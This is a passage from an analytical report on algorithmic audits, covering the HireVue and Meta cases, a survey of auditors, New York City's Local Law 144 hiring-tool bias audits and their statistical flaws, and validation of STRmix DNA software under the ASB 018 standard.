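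ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) is eight pages long and describes the audit as an extended conversation. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, one of its clients, groups that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and a fairness researcher, and asked each how the system might fail them. ORCAA arranged their worries on a grid and agreed with HireVue on which were most urgent. HireVue then listed what it had done or would do about each.

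Using this method, ORCAA found issues that reading code might have missed. HireVue had a person score about 5% of video answers because they contained too little for the software to assess. Minority candidates gave very short answers such as "I don't know" more often, so more of their answers were set aside for a person. HireVue then let the software score short answers, which closed that gap. ORCAA's report gives no figures on whether those candidates then received better or worse scores. HireVue had also not yet checked whether regional accents affected scores.

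In January 2021 HireVue announced the results in a press release (HireVue, 2021) and a blog post by its chief data scientist, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021). Both accurately quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but they described its scope less carefully.

| Subject | ORCAA's report | HireVue's announcements |
|---|---|---|
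| Choice of case | A deliberately "challenging" one, not necessarily representative of the business | "Representative" |
| Coverage | One use of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants; not a comprehensive audit | The early-career assessment, with no warning that custom assessments were excluded |
| Promised fixes | ORCAA took HireVue's word for their status | Caveat not mentioned |

The word "representative" would encourage a customer to apply the verdict to products ORCAA had never examined. Zuloaga defended the choice of case in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* He said that HireVue had been open to a broader audit, that ORCAA had asked for a single case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with what most candidates took. So the narrow scope may well have been the auditor's idea, and a difficult case is a good place to look for problems.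 But ORCAA was also somewhat careless, since its report on one use case states that "every assessment" complies with the main US fair-hiring standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age.

It is unclear how closely ORCAA examined the software. The Markup reported that ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data. Zuloaga said that HireVue had not restricted access, and later told HR Brew that the company's scientists had provided every analysis ORCAA requested. By that account, the client did those analyses itself, and the report gives no impact ratios for any assessment. HireVue hired a second firm, Landers Workforce Science, to examine whether its scores were valid.

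Readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could open the audit, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. When journalists questioned what the audit had shown, O'Neil, its author, told The Markup that she could not comment, leaving HireVue to interpret the report publicly without her. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems for bias, complained that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing material and was undermining the whole field.

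O'Neil has said more about the business in general. She told The Markup that potential clients most often turn her down on their lawyers' advice, because if an audit finds a problem they can't fix, they can no longer claim they didn't know about it. She said in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* that companies would not commission audits without pressure from regulators, lawsuits or bad publicity, and that so far only bad publicity had worked, and only sometimes. ORCAA's report ends by crediting HireVue for volunteering, and ORCAA has an obvious reason to be gracious to volunteers because it depends on them.

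### Meta's election research

Also in 2020, Meta invited academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram on that year's US election. This was research rather than an audit against a fixed standard, but it raises the same questions about independence. It had stronger safeguards than either hiring audit.

Meta paid the costs of the research but did not pay the academics. The academics registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and had the final say over each paper's content. Meta could object to a passage on privacy or legal grounds, but could not block a paper over results it disliked. However, Meta's employees handled the raw data, which the academics could not see.

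Michael Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project from the inside. In *Independence by permission*, published in *Science* in 2023, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. The academics could only ask for data they knew about, and Meta's staff knew far more about what data existed. The academics were free to report what they found, but Meta had decided that the study would happen and set its terms.

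In one of the papers, which was later disputed, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook users from the normal feed, which an algorithm ranks, to one that showed the newest posts first. These users saw more material from untrustworthy sources, so the ranking algorithm appeared to be keeping some of it out.

In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to suppress unreliable news. The experiment ran from late September to late December, so for much of that time it compared the newest-first feed with a ranked feed that carried less unreliable news than usual. They estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views had fallen by about a quarter. The experiment's researchers replied that they had already warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had announced its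 election measures publicly.

Even if both replies are true, readers still don't know the most important fact, which is what the ranked feed was like on each day of the experiment. Meta controlled the system under test and changed it during the test. It had good reasons to limit false news during a tense election, and there is no need to suspect it of tampering with the study. But the academics' freedom to publish could not protect them against such changes. A complete, dated record of changes to the feed would have helped.

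### What auditors report about their work

*Who Audits the Auditors?* is the best source on how typical these difficulties are. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini sent a survey to contacts at the 189 organisations they had identified, and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Of the 152 survey respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit of an AI system. The survey asked about their methods, the obstacles they faced and the regulation they wanted. The figures below come from the 43 auditors who answered a question about what they needed but did not get.

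| Unmet need | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before the system goes into use | 53% |
| Reports of harm after the system goes into use | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Freedom to publish a report | 37% |
| Technical inputs to the system | 35% |

The most common complaints are about what happens after the audit. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the audited organization did not make. An auditor can therefore be independent and correct and still have no effect. Better contract terms on payment and publication help least with this part of the problem.

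A contract with a company evidently does not guarantee auditors the access they need. Among auditors working under contract, 58% said they lacked access to data or technical parts of the system that they needed, compared with 50% of auditors with no contract and none of the companies' in-house auditors. These percentages come from very few people. Only 16 respondents described themselves as contractors, so the 58% represents at most nine of them.

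Even the 65% is imprecise. With 43 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 79%, and that assumes a random sample of auditors, which this was not. Most respondents lived in the United States, and auditors frustrated with their clients may have been more willing to reply.

The survey found that algorithmic audits have little of the standardisation that lets investors compare financial audits. Only 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. About four in five respondents thought the law should require auditors to disclose at least their main results. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven provided any documentation and four linked to results. Several others cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

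Auditors interviewed by The Markup described similar obstacles. O'Sullivan said companies cite trade secrets to keep their algorithms hidden. Raji said auditors who can't get a system's code may risk breaking computer-access laws. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing company, had turned down work when companies demanded to review her audit before it was made public. The pymetrics contract also allowed a review but left the final wording to the auditors. A review before publication lets a company correct mistakes and protect secrets, and it becomes a veto only if the auditor needs the company's agreement to publish.

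### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of weak audits to make a system look sound. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, writing for the German Marshall Fund, compare it to "greenwashing", in which a company gets a reputation for protecting the environment through trivial gestures. They warn that a bad audit can give people a reason to stop asking questions.

In their account, the danger is greatest when nobody has set a standard in advance. A company may audit itself against its own principles, or hire someone else to do so. Privacy settlements with the Federal Trade Commission often require an outside assessment, but the assessor measures the company against its own goals. Google once submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times during the period covered.

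Goodman and Tréhu's main case, a civil rights audit of Facebook, is less clear-cut. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it. The final report, published in 2020, was severe, and called Facebook's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a significant setback for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, welcomed the report but said the company would not make every change it called for.

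The case is better understood as an example of the most common complaint in the survey, that auditees will not commit to acting on what auditors find. Calling it audit-washing seems odd, because the report damaged the company's reputation. The case also shows that auditors chosen by a company can criticize it harshly in public, though the laboratory evidence on lenient auditors might suggest otherwise. HireVue's announcement is closer to audit-washing, since the company presented a narrow, qualified report as evidence about a representative case.

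### Who carries the burden

Others object to relying even on good audits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that audits place the main burden of accountability on those with the fewest resources. Large technology companies have embraced auditing and sell or publish their own tools for it, and AI Now thinks they can easily absorb the expense. It also fears that audits displace stronger remedies, such as bans on certain practices. Even when a system passes every test of accuracy and fairness, the more important question may be whether it should be used at all.

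The objection about resources applies even to audits that the company pays for, because someone outside the company usually has to notice the harm first. A rejected applicant does not know how a model scored other people and cannot commission an audit. HireVue's critics had to file a complaint and attract press attention before the company acted, and outsiders then had to read the report closely to discover how little it covered.

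AI Now's objection is weaker if the alternative is no inspection. Its own examples of effective scrutiny include regulators' investigations into whether a company had broken a clearly defined rule, which also require someone to examine the system. The objection is strongest against policies that make audits voluntary, let companies define harm and leave the public to respond to the results. AI Now also reports that O'Neil would never take on an audit of Facebook, because its harms are too numerous and varied for any simple template.

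### Changing the terms of the audit

Raji and colleagues reviewed auditing in other fields and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account, and that the rules surrounding them need to change. They call for five reforms: a proper method of deciding what to audit, auditors who are selected and paid independently, guaranteed access to data and systems, clear standards, and disclosure of results.

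These measures would have helped to different degrees in the three main cases. If a regulator had chosen the audit's target, it could have picked the HireVue assessments that drew the complaint. Guaranteed access would have let Wilson's team draw its own sample of projects from pymetrics instead of accepting the company's. It would also have helped the academics at Meta, provided it covered records of changes to the feed. Mandatory disclosure would have allowed O'Neil to answer questions if it overrode whatever prevented her from commenting. Independent payment would probably have changed least in the pymetrics audit, where payment was already secure before the auditors reported.

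The scheme proposed by Raji and colleagues also covers what auditors, auditees or others must do after an audit, and legal protection for auditors against retaliation. A duty to respond to findings would address the survey's most common complaint. It could require a company to say publicly which recommended changes it rejected and why, without forcing it to accept them all, since auditors can be wrong too.

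Standards are the most contentious of the reforms. Nearly all the audit systems that Raji and colleagues examined in other fields have specific rules. Facebook's civil rights auditors and ORCAA had no such rules, so they had to decide for themselves what counted as failure. But O'Neil worries that the law will define an audit too narrowly. In the survey, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define audits explicitly and 53% preferred guidelines. In the pymetrics audit, the four-fifths rule gave the auditors something definite to test, but it also gave the company a reason to exclude other kinds of unfairness.

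### How common these problems are

Case reports show what can go wrong, but they are a poor sample for estimating how often it does, because companies decide whether to commission an audit and often whether to publish it. This selection could make the published audits misleading as a group even if each one were honest. Suppose auditors examine 100 systems, half of them faulty, and judge every one correctly. If companies publish all 50 passes but only five of the 50 failures, 91% of the 55 published audits will be favourable.

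The publicly known cases could also overstate how often commissioned audits fail. As with outside audits, undramatic cases attract little attention, and a confidential audit that led a company to repair its product would attract none. To measure the failure rate, researchers would need a register of every audit that companies start, including those they never publish, and a second examination of a random sample of the systems it lists.

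## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City law has, at least on paper, barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Because employers must publish the results, researchers have been able to study more than a hundred of these audits together.

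### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that produces a score, category or recommendation about a person, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its final rule. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

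Whether the law applies therefore depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. For example, an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25% needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same software but gives the score and the interview 40% each doesn't need one, unless it lets the score overrule people's conclusions. The rule also counts only people who have applied for a specific job, so it seems not to cover software used to choose whom a recruiter approaches before they apply.

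An auditor who has helped develop, distribute or use the tool does not count as independent. The auditor also may not work for the employer or the vendor, or hold a significant financial interest in either, but only while the audit lasts. Although the audit is compulsory, the client still commissions it, choosing the auditor and paying the fee. Auditors therefore have the same reason to please clients as the lenient participants in the laboratory experiment.

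The client usually supplies the evidence too. In one of the rule's examples, a vendor collects data on applicants from several employers and gives them to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rule mostly lets the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can leave out some of the historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the published summary discloses the choice. An auditor could use this freedom to ask for more, but the law does not require a vendor to provide it.

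The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It can keep the rest of the audit private. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool. Penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

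### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

As in the pymetrics audit, the central number is the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. The auditor calculates it for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for every combination of the two. Requiring the combinations was an improvement on the pymetrics audit, which left them out.

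Many tools score applicants rather than select them. For these, the auditor finds the median score, works out what share of each group scored above it, and divides that share by the highest share of any group. This ratio is a poor guide to who gets interviewed when an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so both sexes have a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

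The usual benchmark is again the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.8. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines and is not the legal standard for discrimination, so a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether discrimination occurred.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In a hypothetical audit the city published to illustrate its rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and the published ratio might help someone sue under them.

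The people who drafted the law apparently expected that publishing the audits would lead job seekers to avoid employers with bad results and lead employers to demand fairer tools from vendors. This can work only if people can find the audits and the audits describe the tools accurately.

### Collecting 116 audits

The city keeps no central collection of the audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had to search for them. They began in July 2023, when the law took effect, and spent hundreds of hours on employers' careers pages, privacy policies and job adverts, as well as auditors' websites, where one audit sometimes led them to several more. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies. They dropped one report because it disappeared before they had checked their data against it.

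By early November 2024 the researchers had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, had produced over half of the reports. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry survey had found that more than 98% of these companies used software to manage job applications. Not all such software makes the kind of decision that the law covers, so these percentages do not show how many companies broke the law.

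#### Where the data came from

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants the tool had assessed. Another 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real cases for a statistically significant audit. For the remaining 9%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the auditor had used.

Some of the test data had no clear connection to the tool. In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores differ between men and women only by chance, so with enough invented applicants every impact ratio will be close to 1. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Either method would have produced much the same report for a badly biased tool.

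Audits that use real data can also mislead, because the rule lets employers pool their data. An employer can rely on an audit of many companies' applicants if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.5. Other employers using the same tool select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. If they all pool their data, the combined rates are 51% for men and 48% for women, and every employer, including the first, can publish an impact ratio of 0.94.

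Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a published audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. They also found identical results in reports from different employers. All of these were in audits by DCI, and most were for tools made by HireVue. Pooling data across employers may explain the identical results, but the reports did not mention it.

#### What the ratios were

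The published results look reassuring or worrying depending on whether one counts individual impact ratios or whole audits. Wright and colleagues examined 13 distinct reports from the law's first months and found that only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in the larger collection.

Much of the difference arises because one finding is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. Three of these equal 1 by definition, because they belong to the group with the highest selection rate in each set. If each of the other 20 independently had the small chance of falling below 0.8 implied by Wright and colleagues' figures, nearly 40% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The groups overlap, so this is only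 a rough estimate, but it shows that the two findings are fairly consistent.

Many of the low ratios probably involve very small groups. All the low ones that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex. In another of the city's made-up audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so sampling error alone could easily explain the result.

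To limit this problem, the rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The omission makes statistical sense, but it means people in the smallest groups learn the least from the audits. Auditors could instead report these ratios with a margin of error.

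The audits also differed in their arithmetic. The city defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. But 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, because their auditors had divided by the rate of some other group. This can hide a disparity. For example, if three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the third has a ratio of 0.75 against the first but 0.90 against the second. In some tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied.

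Some companies described their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, and it passed tools for which most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

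### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Employers generally learn applicants' race and sex by asking, and many applicants do not answer. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires the auditor to count these people but leave them out of the calculations.

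Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. Take a group $a$ with $a_{app}$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $a_{sel}$, and suppose the race or sex of another $x$ applicants is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants could belong to group $a$, its selection rate $SR_a$ must lie between two limits:

$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x}\;\le\; SR_a\;\le\;\frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

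The group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if the tool selected them all. Dividing these two rates by the highest known selection rate gives the range of possible impact ratios.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the sex of another 25 applicants is unknown. The table lists the men's selection rate as 50%.

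| Assumption about the 25 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 40/125 = 32% | 0.64 |
| All women, all selected | 65/125 = 52% | 1.04 |
| Half women, and those women all rejected | 40/112.5 = 36% | 0.71 |
| Half women, and those women all selected | 52.5/112.5 = 47% | 0.93 |

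The published ratio of 0.80 just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. At the upper end, women would be selected at a higher rate than men. This range holds the men's rate fixed, although some of the 25 may be men. If the 25 could be any mix of men and women, selected or rejected, the range would be almost the same, from 0.64 to 1.05.

Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. This does not mean that 70% of the ratios probably were below 0.8, or that 70% of the tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues say the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, as in the last two rows of the table, the share of ratios that could be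 below 0.8 fell to 28%.

Even this milder calculation is a worst case, in which the tool rejected every missing member of the group. If the tool treated applicants who kept their sex private just like those who disclosed it, the ratio in the example would stay at about 0.80. But Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect these data and concluded that the missing applicants probably do not resemble the known ones. The calculation is most useful for judging how far to trust a particular audit. A reader can ignore 25 missing applicants out of 10,000, but the published ratio means very little when more applicants are missing than known. If a group has only four known applicants, two of them selected, and 25 missing ones, its selection rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

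Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how the tool treated applicants with missing data, but the benefit would be limited. If the auditor in the example disclosed that the tool had selected 10 of the 25, the range would still be 0.64 to 1.05, because all 10 might be men or all might be women. The better solution is to persuade more applicants to answer the question, perhaps by having someone other than the employer hold the answers.

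### Null compliance

Most employers have published no audit, and outsiders cannot tell whether they should have. Wright and colleagues encountered this problem in the autumn of 2023, when 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits the way a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, checking their websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers collected 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool, including a few supplied by employers. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

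An employer might have posted nothing because it used no such tool, had never heard of the law, had decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or had an audit done and kept the result private. An observer cannot treat a missing audit as a violation without knowing whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

The researchers then contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer that used these tools elsewhere said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York in order to comply. If other employers did the same, the law may have changed some hiring without producing any documents for researchers to count.

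Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for using one unaudited tool all year at $547,500, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. An employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to risk the fine. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down. The employer did not reply to their inquiry, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

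The best evidence of withheld audits comes from the auditors. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing system. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Some people in the industry also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

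That last impression seemed to conflict with the 9 low ratios out of 386, and Wright and colleagues suggested selective publication as one explanation. The conflict is less striking given the later finding that 53% of published audits contain at least one low ratio. If the people interviewed counted a tool as violating the rule whenever any group's ratio fell below 0.8, their impression roughly matches the published record. The interviews are still good evidence that clients withhold some audits, because auditors have seen this happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how many audits are withheld.

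Publication has not helped job seekers much either. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, often without success, and fewer than a third of the documents they identified as audit reports were audit reports. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not apply to its tool.

### Enforcement since the Comptroller's audit

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has mostly relied on complaints to find violations. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But applicants who never received a notice have no way to know they were scored by software, so employers that ignore the law completely are the least likely to attract complaints.

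In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations when they checked the same companies.

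The state auditors called these violations potential, and some may turn out to be lawful. Even if half were, the department would have missed most of the real ones. It had no commercial tie to the companies, so the pressure that affects a paid auditor can hardly explain why it overlooked faults in documents that anyone can read. According to DLA Piper, it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

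*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI, also reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an official who watches a recruiter use a score can judge whether the law applies. This would settle some of the cases that researchers can only record as null compliance.

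In 2026 the department also gained a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), written for companies in November. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In August, a Washington Legal Foundation briefing (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings as one of three developments that employers should know about.

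These changes should lead more employers to publish audits. The audits still have to measure the same things, there is still no pass mark, and employers can still choose their own auditors.

### From audit documents to discrimination

The published documents are good evidence about auditing. Without access to the tool, anyone can see from them that an auditor used random numbers, chose the wrong comparison group or knew the race of only a few applicants. Gerchick and colleagues published their data and code, so readers can check their counts too. Their ten recommendations include a central public archive, a standard format that computers can read, and a requirement that employers register an audit before they use a tool. These measures would save hundreds of hours of searching and prevent employers from replacing one audit with another unnoticed.

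The 116 audits can't be used to estimate how much discrimination there is in automated hiring in New York, because nobody knows how many tools are in use or how the unpublished audits turned out. Registration would help only if it also covered employers who believe they are exempt.

Even a complete set of audits would leave a harder problem, because an impact ratio does not account for who was qualified. Suppose 80 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men who apply for a job can do it well, and a tool selects 50 of each. The ratio is a perfect 1, although the tool has rejected at least 30 capable women. If the tool selects every capable applicant and nobody else, the men's ratio is 0.63, and an observer might suspect discrimination against them. An auditor could tell these cases apart by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, as the housing and résumé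 studies did. Local Law 144 allows this but does not require it.

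## Audits done to a standard: DNA software and large online platforms

New York's Local Law 144 prescribes one calculation and leaves most other choices to the auditor. An obvious remedy is a fuller standard that specifies what to test and report. American crime laboratories have had one for DNA software since 2020, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms to be audited yearly against a long list of legal duties. In both fields, outsiders have compared finished audits with what the rules were meant to achieve.

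### DNA mixtures and the likelihood ratio

A swab from a shoe may hold DNA from several people, some of it in tiny amounts. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's DNA fits such a mixture. Prosecutors first used its results in an American courtroom in 2009. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, announced in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

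The analyst gives the program the DNA profile from the crime scene, the suspect's profile, and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The program then reports a likelihood ratio. For a mixture of three people, it might be:

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{DNA results}\mid\text{suspect and two unknown people contributed})}{P(\text{DNA results}\mid\text{three unknown people contributed})}$$

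A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio of 10,000 means that the DNA results are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. It does not mean the odds are 10,000 to 1 that he contributed. Suppose nothing else points to him and 100,000 other people could equally well have left the DNA. The odds that he contributed start at 1 to 100,000, and multiplying by the ratio brings them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

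To test the program, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people and looks for false negatives, where the program gives a low ratio to someone who contributed, and false positives, where it gives a high ratio to someone who did not. The laboratory can't just mark each ratio right or wrong, because nobody knows the correct ratio for most mixtures.

### Five validation reports

A laboratory has to test DNA software before using it on real cases, even though the developer has already tested it. The standard for both rounds of testing is ASB 018, published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. According to the board's factsheet, the laboratory's tests should establish the range of DNA profiles on which the software works well.

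*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these validations as audits and compares them with the standard. The researchers found five reports in a public repository, all on versions of STRmix, by laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. All five could be read as meeting every requirement. But the reports fell well short of what a validation was supposed to achieve, which the researchers worked out from the standard and the factsheet.

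None of the five reports used the failures it observed to limit the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse. Some reports set a range of ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that the laboratory would call inconclusive. Such a range would not stop the laboratory from presenting a false positive with a ratio of a million. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's responded to several false negatives by advising analysts to be cautious.

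A validation can miss errors that matter in casework if it gives the software the true number of contributors to a DNA mixture. Analysts often get this number wrong. In New York's second validation, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several false negatives followed. But Maryland and Palm Beach gave the program the true number, which no analyst knows in a real case. Maryland reported false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". These rates exclude any errors that would have resulted from its analysts misjudging the number of contributors.

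Jin and colleagues also found that the reports left out details an outsider would need to check their claims. For example, no laboratory stated the range of samples it intended to analyse, so a reader cannot tell whether the test samples were representative. No report discussed whether the laboratory had tested enough samples. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for false positives and false negatives, and New York tested 40. If a program handled all 17 correctly, its true failure rate on such mixtures could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence, compared with 7% if it handled all 40 correctly.

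### "Consider" and "address"

The standard permits all this because many of its requirements name a topic without stating what the laboratory must do about it. It uses four terms for performance. Accuracy is how close the ratio is to the correct value, where that is known. Sensitivity is how reliably the program detects contributors, specificity is how reliably it excludes everyone else, and precision is how little the ratio varies between runs.

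| Wording in ASB 018 | What a laboratory could do and still comply |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Report error rates without stating what rate would be too high |
| "Consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors | Observe how the ratio changes, but measure error rates with the true number |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test precision on a single four-person mixture |
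| Determine the system's "limitations" | Advise analysts to be careful |

The standard also has separate requirements for error rates and for the choices analysts make, so a laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how those choices affect the error rates. Its definition of validation mentions "predetermined specifications", but the standard does not require laboratories to write any down. A laboratory that has not decided beforehand what would count as failure can describe almost any result as expected.

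A stricter rule might require the laboratory to set a maximum false negative rate before testing, measure the rate using its own analysts' estimates, and stop using the software on any type of sample for which the rate exceeded that maximum. Jin and colleagues recommend this sort of wording, which specifies minimum activities and names who is responsible for each. They would also involve people from outside laboratories in writing the standard, because laboratories want flexibility. Flexibility has some merit, since laboratories handle different cases and a fixed threshold can become the only thing anyone tests, as the four-fifths rule did in the pymetrics audit. But a standard can let laboratories choose their own thresholds while requiring them to do so before they see the results.

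The study has some large limitations. Only Maryland's report claimed to follow ASB 018, and three of the others predate it. The researchers took the most permissive reading wherever the wording was ambiguous, and an accreditation body might be stricter. The five reports were volunteered and may not be typical of the roughly one hundred that should exist for STRmix in the United States. Two of its authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. These limitations don't affect the main point about the standard's wording, which anyone can check by reading the standard.

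#### Who validates and who relies on it

The laboratory that validates the software also wants to use it, and every limit it sets reduces the work it can do. The developer may also be involved. According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, a developer of STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 seems to be written on the assumption that the laboratory does the testing, but it does not forbid the laboratory from delegating it.

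Judges nevertheless treat compliance as a sign of reliability. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court found that a genotyping program complied with the relevant standards, including the board's, and counted this in favour of admitting its results, so a jury could hear evidence partly because a laboratory had "addressed" a problem.

In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. If a laboratory never set a range, the defendant can't make the simplest form of this argument for excluding the results.

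### Yearly audits of large platforms

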